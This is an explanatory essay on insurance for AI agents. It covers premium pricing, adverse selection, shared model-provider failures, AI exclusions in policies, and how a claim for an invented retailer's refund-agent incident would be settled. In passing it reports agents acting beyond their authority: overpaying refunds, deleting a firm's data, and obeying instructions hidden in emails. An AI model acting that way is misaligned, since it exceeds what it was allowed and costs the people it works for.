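S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit. The discount v reflects how well the trace proves the cause, and ρ is the share of the remaining loss the customer bears after the deductible. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of causing a $300,000 loss, under a policy with the retailer's deductible and limit. If v is 0.8 and ρ is 0.1, the expected covered loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $250,000, or $18,000.

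Finally, the premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR95.

Here θ is an ordinary margin, and λ sets how heavily the insurer charges for the tail.

In a worked example, a coding agent fixes a date-handling bug and then changes the format of a live database. Eight of its ten actions are reads or tests and score zero. Editing the code scores 0.081 and changing the live database scores 0.621. Xu and colleagues calculate a 22.1% chance of losing $29,200, an expected loss of $6,453 and a CVaR95 of about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administration fee, the premium is $12,324.

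Two steps in this example look wrong. The calculation uses only the worst action as the tail, but the worst fifth of ten actions is two. Averaging both lowers the chance of loss to about 13%. The CVaR95 also seems too low, because if more than 5% of runs lose $29,200, the average of the worst 5% should be at least that much. The two corrections nearly cancel out in the premium, which is about $12,800, but the expected loss falls by about 40%.

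### Results on a simulated portfolio

To test the method, Xu and colleagues simulated five sets of 5,000 episodes of financial, coding, document and customer support work. They compared each episode's price with its "true" expected loss. Charging the same premium for every episode gave an average error of $17,700. Using the customer, task and trace together to set the premium reduced the average error to $569.

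The uniform premium is a weak baseline. The simulation's settings imply an expected loss of about $75,000 for a financial task and under $300 for a document task. Under a single premium, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. No sensible insurer would charge the same premium for a document assistant and an agent that moves funds, and pricing by type of task alone would eliminate much of the error.

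A more serious problem is that the true losses were simulated, and no insurer had paid any of them. The simulation drew a hidden probability of failure for each episode, multiplied it by an assumed average cost for that type of work, and called the result the true loss. It then generated the trace's risk scores from the same hidden probability, with a little random noise, so a method that used those scores was bound to do well. On real coding runs, whose traces were not generated from a known probability of failure, the same kind of score was only modestly better than guessing.

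The comparison also prices each episode from its own finished trace. An insurer normally has to quote before the agent starts work, when only earlier traces are available. Xu and colleagues suggest a premium that rises or falls during a run, which would use information from the run but leave the customer unsure of the price.

They also tested the method on 1,000 real coding traces, and it again priced far more accurately than a uniform premium. The dollar losses, however, still came from the researchers' rules.

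An expert audit supports the rules more than the loss amounts. A reviewer checked suggested labels for 300 of the real traces and accepted 295 unchanged. People often accept a suggested answer they would not have chosen themselves, so independent labelling would have been a harder test. The explanation of the loss was rated fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. Xu and colleagues say that the audit cannot confirm the size of the losses.

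The formula did less well on solvency, which the researchers measured as how often a year's premiums covered claims and administration without capital or reinsurance. Premiums were sufficient in 23.8% of simulations with λ at 0.3 and in 79.8% with λ at 1.0. The figures for an earlier formula were 1.7% and 4.5%, but its premium in the database example was $3,732, less than the expected loss, so it was almost certain to fall short.

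Premiums that cover losses in 79.8% of years still fall short in about one year out of five. The 23.8% rate is surprisingly low, since premiums well above expected losses should nearly always cover thousands of independent claims. Either the simulated premiums were based on loss estimates that were too low, or the losses were strongly correlated or extremely uneven in size. Charging more for the tail also drives buyers away. The share of simulated episodes for which insurance was worth buying fell from 100% with no tail charge to 78.7% at λ = 0.3 and 51.5% at λ = 1.0.

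The formula for combining a trace with a customer's assets and contract could be useful once insurers have claims data to put into it. For now, the $569 measures how well the method recovers numbers its designers generated, so the retailer should not expect similar accuracy.

### Adverse selection

If an insurer cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same premium, and the careful ones may leave, a problem known as adverse selection. Suppose an insurer covers three equally large groups of retailers. Their expected covered losses are $75,000, $225,000 and $375,000 a year, and every retailer will pay up to 1.8 times its own expected loss. The insurer needs a 60% loss ratio.

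| Groups still insured | Average covered loss | Premium | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $225,000 | $375,000 | The safest, who will pay at most $135,000 |
| Middle and riskiest | $300,000 | $500,000 | The middle group, who will pay at most $405,000 |
| Riskiest only | $375,000 | $625,000 | Nobody |

The hypothetical retailer is in the middle group. It was willing to buy insurance at a price that would have covered its own losses and the insurer's costs, but it ends up uninsured. Xu and colleagues produced the same spiral in a simulation, where financial customers were the last to remain.

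Agents are prone to this because the differences that matter are hard to see from outside. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar capability and age. The results varied widely, apparently because some developers had better safeguards. Trout and colleagues also report that nearly half of surveyed underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported mature controls over autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, so some underwriters may have better customers, but the gap is large.

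Testing can stop the spiral. If an insurer could tell the three groups apart, it would charge them $125,000, $375,000 and $625,000, and all three would buy. But the tests have to be cheap enough. A $30,000 evaluation would raise the safest group's premium to $155,000, more than those retailers will pay.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a customer less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose the retailer could spend $60,000 a year on daily checks of its refund totals and prevent one loss event a year on average. Without insurance, the checks would save it $123,000 a year, so it would pay for them. With the policy above, they would save it only the $48,000 that it bears itself, which is less than they cost. The insurer would save the other $75,000 but has no staff at the retailer to do the checks.

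A discount can fix this. If the insurer takes $30,000 off the premium in return for the checks, the retailer gains $18,000 a year and the insurer gains $45,000. Deductibles also help, because they leave the customer with part of every loss. The insurer needs evidence of the checks, such as a daily log, because otherwise the retailer could accept the discount and skip the checks.

Besides becoming careless, an insured retailer might give its agent more authority, for example by letting it pay $5,000 without approval instead of $500, or by giving it access to supplier payments. Xu and colleagues add that if a policy pays for everything, the company that built the agent has less reason to make it safe. An insurer can reduce that problem by recovering its payments from that company when it is at fault, as far as the company's contract allows.

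Insurers have sometimes made a risky activity safer. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, US insurers and anaesthetists began a project that pooled claims to find out what was going wrong, and doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues call the project a major cause of the fall, though other medical advances over the two decades probably helped.

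They acknowledge that the record is weaker in cyber insurance, where many scholars doubt that insurers have improved security much. Ransomware insurance can encourage attacks by making victims more likely to pay. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers' effectiveness depends on the type of risk, customer, insurer and market. Agents pose several difficulties for insurers, including that they are new, change rapidly and face attackers who hide instructions in emails or web pages.

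### Why pooling fails when everyone has the same loss

The $9,000 capital charge in the retailer's premium was based on the assumption that customers' losses were independent. But one faulty model update could cause losses for many customers at once. Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model of a common shock.

Suppose N insured firms each make an average claim of μ₀ in a normal year. With probability q, the year brings a shock that affects them all and raises the average claim to μ₁. The average claim across the portfolio varies for two reasons: individual firms have good or bad luck within a year, and some years bring the shock. The variance is the sum of these two parts:

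variance of the average claim = [(1 − q)V₀ + qV₁] / N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

V₀ and V₁ are the variances of one firm's claims in a normal year and a shock year. The part due to individual luck is divided by N, so it shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds customers, but the part due to the shock does not contain N and stays the same.

For the invented retailers, μ₀ is $225,000. Suppose that once every 50 years, on average, a faulty model update costs every insured retailer the full $1 million limit, on top of its ordinary claims. Then q is 2%, μ₁ is $1,225,000, and the shock contributes a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98) × $1 million, or $140,000.

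| Insured retailers | Standard deviation of average claim, independent losses | With the common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $34,500 | $144,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,900 | $140,400 |
| 10,000 | $3,500 | $140,000 |

An insurer with 1,000 of these retailers as customers would collect $375 million in premiums and face about $1.2 billion in claims in a shock year. Xu and colleagues prove that if an insurer's assets per customer are below μ₁, its chance of ruin approaches at least q as the portfolio grows. For this insurer, the chance of ruin is at least 2% a year, however many retailers it insures.

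The shock adds only $20,000 a year to each retailer's expected covered loss. But because it is more frequent than once in 200 years, the insurer has to hold capital for it, about $1 million per retailer. At a 10% return, that costs $100,000 a year instead of $9,000. With running costs and profit unchanged, the premium rises from $375,000 to about $486,000. If the shock were a one-in-250-year event, a strict one-in-200 rule would require no capital for it, although the shock would still bankrupt the insurer if it happened.

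Leung and colleagues conclude that insurance against a failure at a major model provider is unworkable because losses are not independent and the necessary premium would exceed anything customers would pay. They are right that the losses are not independent, but whether the premium would be too high depends on the numbers. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss on each retailer in such a failure, and some retailers would still buy at $486,000. Finding the capital may be harder, since 10,000 such policies would require the insurer to hold about $10 billion.

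### Where shared failures come from

Model providers are the best-known source of common shocks, but Trout and colleagues describe several others. The cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on. A fault in a popular agent product can affect all its customers, and a court ruling that expands liability can raise the cost of many existing policies at once. Agents from different firms can also trigger reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes. So far, these interactions between agents have not caused a catastrophic loss.

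Using different suppliers spreads risk less than it appears to. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that switching vendors may change nothing if both use the same underlying model. The paper is about models that insurers use in their own work, but the same is true of agents. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports that the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen have warned that losses can spread even where the providers differ. For example, models from competing companies can be vulnerable to the same hidden instruction.

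Nobody has good estimates of how likely any of this is. Trout and colleagues consider the risk low or manageable for now, because most agents do narrow jobs, but expect that to change quickly. The insurance broker Aon has also warned that failures at major technology providers could cause systemic losses for insurers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

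### Limiting or sharing the shock

The simplest response is to exclude losses caused by failures at model providers, which Trout and colleagues advise doing until insurers can price them. The retailer could then keep its $375,000 premium but would bear the full loss from any such failure. The exclusion could also leave the original refund incident uninsured if the vendor's update had introduced a faulty new model. To prove that the model was at fault, the insurer might have to rerun the requests on it without the vendor's software, and few claims would be large enough to justify that work.

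A sublimit, which is a lower limit for one kind of loss, is less drastic than an exclusion. If the policy paid at most $200,000 for an event that began at a model provider, the shock would contribute a standard deviation of $28,000 instead of $140,000. The insurer would need about a fifth as much capital for the shock, and the premium would be about $390,000. That is about $15,000 more than the premium with an exclusion, but the policy would cover some of the retailer's loss in a shock year.

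Reinsurance, which insurers buy from other insurers, moves the shock to a company that may also cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Those disasters are unrelated to model updates, so the reinsurer can spread the risk in a way that an insurer specialising in AI cannot. Cyber insurers already pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. But a reinsurer that backs ten AI insurers whose customers all use the same model is exposed to the same shock through all ten.

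Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds need a clear trigger, such as an earthquake of a certain strength. Leung and colleagues explain that AI has no accepted trigger, because a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may not match the losses that customers suffer. A bond that paid out after 12 hours of downtime would not have covered the refund incident, because the agent never stopped working.

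In a mutual, the customers own the insurer. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, US nuclear operators used a mutual and inspected one another's plants, and serious incidents declined sharply. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for the companies that develop the most advanced models. A mutual of retailers could share loss records and enforce good practice, but if its members all used the same model, they would all claim at once, with only each other to pay the claims. Leung and colleagues therefore expect mutuals to keep ordinary losses and buy outside cover for larger ones.

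### Where private cover ends

Governments can cover losses that nobody else will. For US nuclear accidents, ordinary insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for both. Trout and colleagues favour a similar structure for AI because companies would still pay for a large part of any disaster. By contrast, they call the US terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy, which may have encouraged carelessness. Leung and colleagues expect a government scheme for AI to come last, after exclusions, sublimits and mutuals, because no disaster has yet created the political pressure for one. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy interventions to help the US develop a private market for AI insurance.

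Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. They compare the smaller catastrophes to the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the US tens of billions of dollars, and the larger ones to the COVID-19 pandemic. A model failure that cost 50,000 firms $1 million each would total $50 billion.

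The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb for total damage, and insurers could owe far less. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurers pay for only 1% to 10% of cyber losses. At those rates, a $50 billion failure would produce $500 million to $5 billion in claims. If most firms that use agents bought cover, claims from the same failure could be ten times as large or more, so private insurers might reach their limit at a much lower level of total damage.

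## What current policies cover and how a claim is settled

An insurer pays only for losses the contract covers, even if it has set a sensible premium. The invented retailer's net loss from the refund incident was $105,000. Whether it can recover any of that from an insurer depends on the wording of its policies, which may have been written without agents in mind.

### How to read a policy for an agent's mistake

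The table lists the terms that matter most, using the hypothetical policy from the premium calculation.

| Term | What it decides | In the refund incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen before the insurer owes anything | There was no break-in, outage or lawsuit |
| Insured party | Whose losses or liabilities count | The retailer, but not its vendor |
| Type of loss | First-party, third-party or both | First-party, because the retailer lost its own money |
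| Exclusions | Which causes or losses remove cover | Possibly AI in general, or faults at a model provider |
| Deductible and limit | How much of each loss the insurer pays | $50,000 and $1 million per event |
| Aggregation clause | Which losses count as one event | One event or 1,200 |
| Conditions | What the insured has to do | Report the loss promptly, keep the traces, cooperate with the investigation |

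It makes sense to check the trigger before looking for an AI exclusion, because an exclusion only matters for losses that the policy would otherwise pay. A manager who looks only for an exclusion and finds none may wrongly assume that the firm has cover.

The retailer's answers on its insurance application also matter. Trout and colleagues note that businesses often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose. If the retailer had written that staff checked refund totals every day, the insurer could try to cancel the policy after learning that nobody had looked at them for nine days.

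### Silent coverage in ordinary policies

Some US insurers explicitly exclude AI losses and some explicitly cover them, but most do neither. This finding comes from a study of insurers' filings by the research organisation RAND, described in Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. A customer whose policy is without explicit wording may reasonably expect cover if the loss otherwise fits the policy, but a dispute with the insurer is more likely.

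If a policy doesn't mention AI, the omission would probably make no difference in the refund incident. The table shows how four common policies would apply if none of them mentioned AI.

| Policy | What it normally covers | Would it pay for the agent's overpayments? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Costs of a hack, data breach or system outage | Probably not, because nobody broke in and the agent kept running |
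| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Claims by clients over mistakes in the firm's services | No, though the vendor's policy might pay if the retailer sued the vendor |
| General liability | Claims for injury, property damage and wrongs such as libel | No |
| Crime | Theft and certain kinds of fraud | Probably not, unless somebody tricked the agent into paying |

Coverage is less clear for other incidents. Some cyber policies pay to restore data after a hack or after an employee deletes it by accident. PocketOS's agent was neither an employee nor an intruder, so an insurer could argue that neither provision covers the data the agent deleted.

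"Unauthorized access" to a computer system is a common trigger for coverage under cyber policies. Leung and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this term applies when an outsider hides instructions in an email and an agent obeys them. It is similarly unclear whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication under crime policies. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their wording, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). One question for the industry is whether the usual definition of an attacker includes an autonomous agent.

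Wrong answers to customers may fit better under professional liability insurance. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the cyber insurer Coalition, says in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that firms with errors and omissions cover may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot outputs.

Even insurers avoid saying publicly which policy covers which AI loss. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four such losses: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a defective output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. They wrote that each would involve different policies but, as Hinton (2026) observes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, did not say which ones.

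### Exclusions for AI

Verisk, a data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The table combines Verisk's description of them, taken from Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), with invented examples.

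| Form | What it removes | A claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A building manager's agent turns off the heating, and a burst pipe floods a tenant's shop |
| CG 40 48 | General liability cover for personal and advertising injury only | A retailer's agent falsely tells customers that a supplier is bankrupt |
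| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations cover for bodily injury and property damage | A shelf designed with generative AI collapses on a customer |

"Personal and advertising injury" is a group of legal wrongs that includes libel. None of the three forms affects the refund loss, which general liability insurance would not have covered anyway.

The forms define generative AI broadly. In the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, the term covers any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses". A refund agent built on a language model clearly qualifies. The word "responses" could also include simpler systems, such as a production-line camera that labels items as good or defective. Trout and colleagues think the definition is workable for an exclusion, but they suggest that policies meant to cover AI should distinguish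 systems that only return content from agents that act.

W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has gone much further with an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability and for two policies that protect company directors and managers of benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse, the exclusion removes cover for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands to investigate AI risks. Hinton explains that this would exclude lawsuits against executives who exaggerated their company's AI abilities or disclosed too little about its use of AI. Jones Day (2026) quote Berkley's definition of AI, which begins with "any machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD's definition uses the same words and includes systems that only make predictions.

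Berkley's wording could leave the hypothetical retailer with an unpaid loss even if the retailer never bought a Berkley policy. If the vendor's professional liability policy contained the same wording, the vendor would have to pay the retailer's claim from its own money, and a small vendor might not have enough.

Nobody knows how many policies contain these exclusions. ISO forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but Hinton reports that RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the three AI forms. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to use AI exclusions, though some have not put them into effect. State regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a news report that Allen cites. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes,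 2026) reports an August count of 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. These figures show that insurers want the option of excluding AI, but a customer still has to read its own renewal documents to find out whether its policy does.

### The dispute over "arising out of"

All three ISO forms exclude injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. US courts often interpret that phrase broadly, requiring only some causal connection. This broad reading conflicts with the courts' tendency to interpret exclusions narrowly and to resolve unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it.

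Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to write safety instructions for a ladder, edits the text and approves it for printing. The instructions omit the weight limit, and a customer falls. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because AI wrote the instructions. The manager's firm could answer that the injury arose from a careless approval, and that the policy would have covered it if an employee had written the same text. The link to AI would be even weaker if a warehouse worker injured a visitor while following a work schedule written by AI.

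Some insurers use even broader wording. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. The insurer would have a good chance of refusing even the warehouse claim under that wording.

Insurers have reasonable grounds for wanting AI exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, and that insurers have little loss history to price them with. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk", leaving the customer with no policy. A broadly worded exclusion is also cheaper to apply, since the insurer doesn't have to measure how much AI contributed to each loss.

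The critics mainly argue that AI is now part of so much ordinary work that a broad exclusion removes cover for ordinary losses. John Doyle, chief executive of the large insurance broker Marsh, said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI changes an existing risk, nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. Phillips adds that an insurer could contest a claim because somebody used an AI tool, even if human error was the main cause.

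Marsh earns money by arranging insurance and Verisk by supplying insurers with forms, so neither is neutral. Studer's argument is persuasive for a firm whose staff use AI all day, because a broad exclusion could leave the firm paying for insurance that rarely applies. Excluding only losses that AI mainly caused would preserve more cover, but somebody would then have to prove the main cause, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, said in July that there was not yet a leading court case on how to read the exclusions.

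### Policies that name AI losses

Insurers that do cover AI losses sell different products. Munich Re's aiSure, which began in 2018, insures an AI vendor's performance guarantee. The vendor promises its customers a certain level of performance and pays them if the system falls short, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor. The refund agent's vendor could use aiSure to insure a promised limit on how many decisions an update may change.

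Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers legal liability. When this cover launched in 2025, it applied when an AI system failed "to perform as intended", according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. Armilla (2026) now also lists claims arising from an agent's incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and mistakes in passing cases to people. It offers limits of up to $25 million and includes an independent certification of the AI system with each policy.

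The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells insurance together with a safety standard and audits (Fortune, 2025). Leung and colleagues put its coverage limit at $50 million. They also list Testudo, a Lloyd's-backed startup that began insuring mid-sized companies in January 2026, and HSB, a Munich Re company that launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March.

Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy that comes closer to the invented retailer's needs. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell it from 1 January 2027 to US businesses whose AI agents act for them. The policy covers liability and the policyholder's own losses from an "AI Incident", for example when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output.

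Other insurers add AI cover to a cyber policy through an endorsement, which amends the standard contract. Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* describes this kind of cover in Prime One, a cyber policy for larger firms. Hinton's account of the RAND study describes more specific endorsements from Coalition and AXA XL.

The last column of the table is an inference from the public descriptions, and the contract could require more.

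| Product | What triggers payment | Whose loss it covers | What the customer would probably have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below a guaranteed level | What the vendor owes under its guarantee | Measurements below that level |
| Armilla | Model errors, harmful output or agent failures | Mostly losses to others | A claim against the firm, and the AI failure behind it |
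| AIUC | Agent failures that create liability | Losses to others | A claim against the firm, with an audit as part of the product |
| Cowbell AI Liability | An "AI Incident" | The firm's own losses and losses to others | The incident and, for lost funds, that nobody could recover them |
| Coalition endorsement | AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes | Cyber losses | A security failure or a fraudulent instruction |
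| AXA XL endorsement | Poisoned training data, unlicensed training data or breaches of the EU AI Act | Losses of firms that develop their own AI | One of the named events |

The reversed refund incident, in which the agent wrongly refuses refunds to 1,200 customers, fits Armilla's description once those customers make claims. The original incident fits it poorly because no outsider lost money.

Cowbell's policy might not pay for the overpayments either. Its "Direct Transaction Loss" cover applies to unrecovered money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. Nobody manipulated the refund agent, and it had permission to pay up to $500 without approval. The retailer would have to argue that nine days without a check of the totals was a control failure, and the insurer could reply that there was no control to fail. The $15,000 forensic bill looks easier to claim, since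 the policy covers the cost of investigating an incident, but a $50,000 deductible would leave the retailer paying all of it. Before buying such a policy, the retailer should ask whether "control failures" includes an authorised agent misreading a vague rule.

The limits are large enough for this retailer, whose total losses exceed about $1.3 million in only one year out of 20, but too small for the biggest companies. Trout and colleagues write that the largest deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than the current maximum of about $50 million, and that existing products are expensive and often narrow.

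US buyers also have to check what kind of insurer issues a policy. RAND found no standalone AI policies in the "admitted" market, where insurers file their forms with state regulators. Specialist policies from outside that market can be sound, but state guarantee funds generally don't protect their customers if the insurer fails.

### How much of the cover is only advertised

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, existing policy types and exclusions, using public material up to May 2026. Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 had no relevant public position. They classed 52.7% of the other 461 as affirmatively covered, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded.

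The 52.7% measures what insurers advertise. If a product page named a threat, such as hallucination, the three human coders recorded affirmative cover and did not have to see the contract. They counted a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" for every threat it could plausibly include. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their figure as an upper limit on the cover that public material reveals.

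Under this method, products advertised as covering more threats receive more affirmative codes. AIUC received them for 44 threats and aiSure for only 12, although aiSure's guarantee has a measurable threshold and may be easier to claim on. Google Cloud's AI insurance programme received silent codes because its public material named no individual threats. Coalition's AI endorsement received 41 affirmative codes, including one for hallucination, but RAND read Coalition's wording as narrower than general cover for faulty AI output. The two studies may have examined different versions of the product, but a customer who relied on the advertised list could have less cover than they expected.

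The excluded share may also be too low. Leung and colleagues counted the Verisk forms as excluding only three threats, though they expect a broad reading of "arising out of" to exclude many more. If the forms excluded 39 threats, as Berkley's professional liability exclusion does, and the extra 36 combinations previously had no code, the excluded share would rise from 19.7% to 25.6% and the affirmative share would fall to 48.9%, just under half.

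The matrix also counts every combination equally, so a startup's policy with a few dozen customers has the same weight as the standard cyber insurance that thousands of firms hold. A broker can use the matrix to see which insurers to ask about a threat, but it doesn't give the probability that a claim will succeed.

None of the affirmative products covers shadow AI, the tools that employees use without the firm's approval, and several exclusions rule it out. A firm that buys AI insurance should therefore know which agents its staff are running.

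### One event or 1,200

Suppose the invented retailer had a policy that covered its own losses from agent errors, including investigators' fees, with a $50,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per event. If the refund incident was one event, the insurer owes

min(max($105,000 − $50,000, 0), $1,000,000) = $55,000.

If each refund was a separate event, the insurer owes nothing, because the average refund was $140 and even the forensic bill was below the deductible. The insurer also owes nothing if each of the nine days was an event, because the daily loss was less than $12,000.

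The insurer could argue that the agent made 1,200 separate decisions about different customers with different excuses. The retailer could answer that a single update changed all of them, and could replay the requests with the old and new versions to support this. The outcome depends on the aggregation clause, which often combines losses from "related" acts or errors without defining the term. Trout and colleagues note that courts traditionally consider closeness in time and place, which helps little when an agent serves customers all over a country.

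They suggest that the contract should state what makes separate losses count as one, for example whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset are a single loss. The retailer could ask for a clause that combines all losses from the same version of an agent applying the same rule. That would settle the refund dispute in its favour without anyone having to find the faulty step in 1,200 traces.

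When losses are large, the retailer benefits from treating them as separate events, and the insurer benefits from combining them. Two faulty updates might each cost the retailer $900,000. The insurer would owe $1 million if they counted as one event, but $850,000 for each, or $1.7 million in total, if they counted as two. The retailer should therefore test a proposed clause on both small and large losses before signing. The same question arose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

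### When the fault may lie in the model

Trout and colleagues admit that the exclusion they recommend for failures at model providers is much easier to write than to apply. Without good technical logs, they say, it is often impossible to tell whether a model's hallucination or a configuration error caused a loss.

In the refund incident, suppose the update combined a new model from the provider with new instructions written by the vendor. An investigator replays the 1,200 requests with each combination and gets these invented results:

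| | Old vendor instructions | New vendor instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% paid | 50% paid |
| New model | 55% paid | 100% paid |

Keeping the old model would have prevented 600 of the refunds, and keeping the old instructions would have prevented 540. If the policy excludes every loss that a model failure contributed to, the insurer may owe nothing. If it excludes only losses that a model failure mainly caused, the test gives no clear answer. The two sides might compromise by using the Shapley value, which assigns 54% of the increase to the model and 46% to the instructions. The insurer would then pay about $25,000 of the $55,000.

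The new model may also not have "failed" if it meets the provider's specifications and only applies the phrase "exceptional circumstances" to more cases than the old model did. The retailer could then argue that the exclusion doesn't apply.

If the old versions are no longer available, nobody can run this test, and the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. In US law, the customer generally has to show that a loss falls within the policy's cover, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies, so missing evidence would tend to help the retailer. An insurer can reverse this by moving the restriction from an exclusion into the trigger, for example by covering only "errors originating in the insured's own configuration". The retailer would then have to prove where the error came from, using records that the vendor and the model provider hold.

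### From the first report to the payment

A claim for the refund incident would normally go through these steps:

1. The retailer reports the loss as soon as it discovers it, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. Late notice can cost it the cover.
2. It preserves the traces and asks the insurer to approve the forensic firm, because many policies pay only for investigators the insurer has accepted.
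3. It submits a proof of loss, which gives the amount, the baseline and the evidence for both.
4. The insurer's claims adjuster checks the trigger, the exclusions and the amount. The insurer may pay the undisputed part while it contests the rest.
5. After paying, the insurer can try to recover its money from whoever caused the loss.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers train adjusters to understand AI, and that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling major claims. For a $105,000 loss, a full report could easily cost more than the amount in dispute. Replaying a few hundred requests and reviewing a sample blind would probably be enough.

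The choice of baseline changes the insurance payment by a larger percentage than it changes the loss. Under the loose reading of the refund rule, the overpayment falls 23%, from $109,200 to $84,000. If the value of the returned goods stays the same, the insurer's payment falls by nearly half, from $55,000 to $29,800, because the deductible is fixed. An insurer therefore has a strong reason to argue that staff would have paid many of the refunds anyway.

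Disputes can also arise between insurers. If an agent exposes customers' data and gives them bad advice, a cyber insurer and an AI insurer might each expect the other to pay. Armilla and Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, launched a combined product in February 2026 that sets rules in advance for dividing a loss between their policies. Armilla also advises buyers to ask whether their policy defines how to determine that AI caused a loss or leaves that decision to the insurer when a claim arrives. Armilla has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells an alternative, but the question is a good one to ask any insurer.

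The retailer also has to coordinate its insurance claim with its claim against the vendor. Suppose the insurer pays $55,000 and the vendor later pays the $60,000 its contract allows. Together, the payments exceed the $105,000 loss by $10,000, which the retailer can't keep. If the policy lets the retailer recover its uninsured loss first, the retailer keeps $50,000 of the vendor's payment and the insurer gets $10,000. If the insurer is repaid first, it takes $55,000 and the retailer gets only $5,000. The retailer should also get the insurer's consent before settling with the vendor, because giving up its claim could end the insurer's right to recover from the vendor.

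There is little evidence yet of how insurers handle such claims in practice. In October, Doyle described "very limited claim activity to date" involving AI, and no insurer seems to have published a paid or disputed claim under a policy written specifically for AI.

### Escrow and payments agreed in advance

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding much of this argument by settling the terms before the agent starts work. Under its Agentic Risk Standard, each job has a signed agreement that specifies the task, the payment, the test for success, and the deadlines for delivery, claims and disputes.

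For jobs where the customer risks only the fee, such as making slides, a third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it to the agent's provider once the work passes a test. Escrow isn't enough when the agent must handle the customer's money before anyone can check the result. For those jobs, an underwriter charges a premium and promises to reimburse the customer for specified failures. The underwriter can also require the provider to deposit collateral, which the provider loses if the job fails.

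Suppose a firm asks an agent to exchange $200,000 for euros at close to the market rate. The firm puts the agent's $200 fee in escrow and pays the underwriter a premium, and the provider deposits $10,000. The agent receives the $200,000 only after these payments. If an evaluator finds that the agent's rate was 3% below the market rate, the firm receives $6,000, and the underwriter takes that amount from the provider's deposit.

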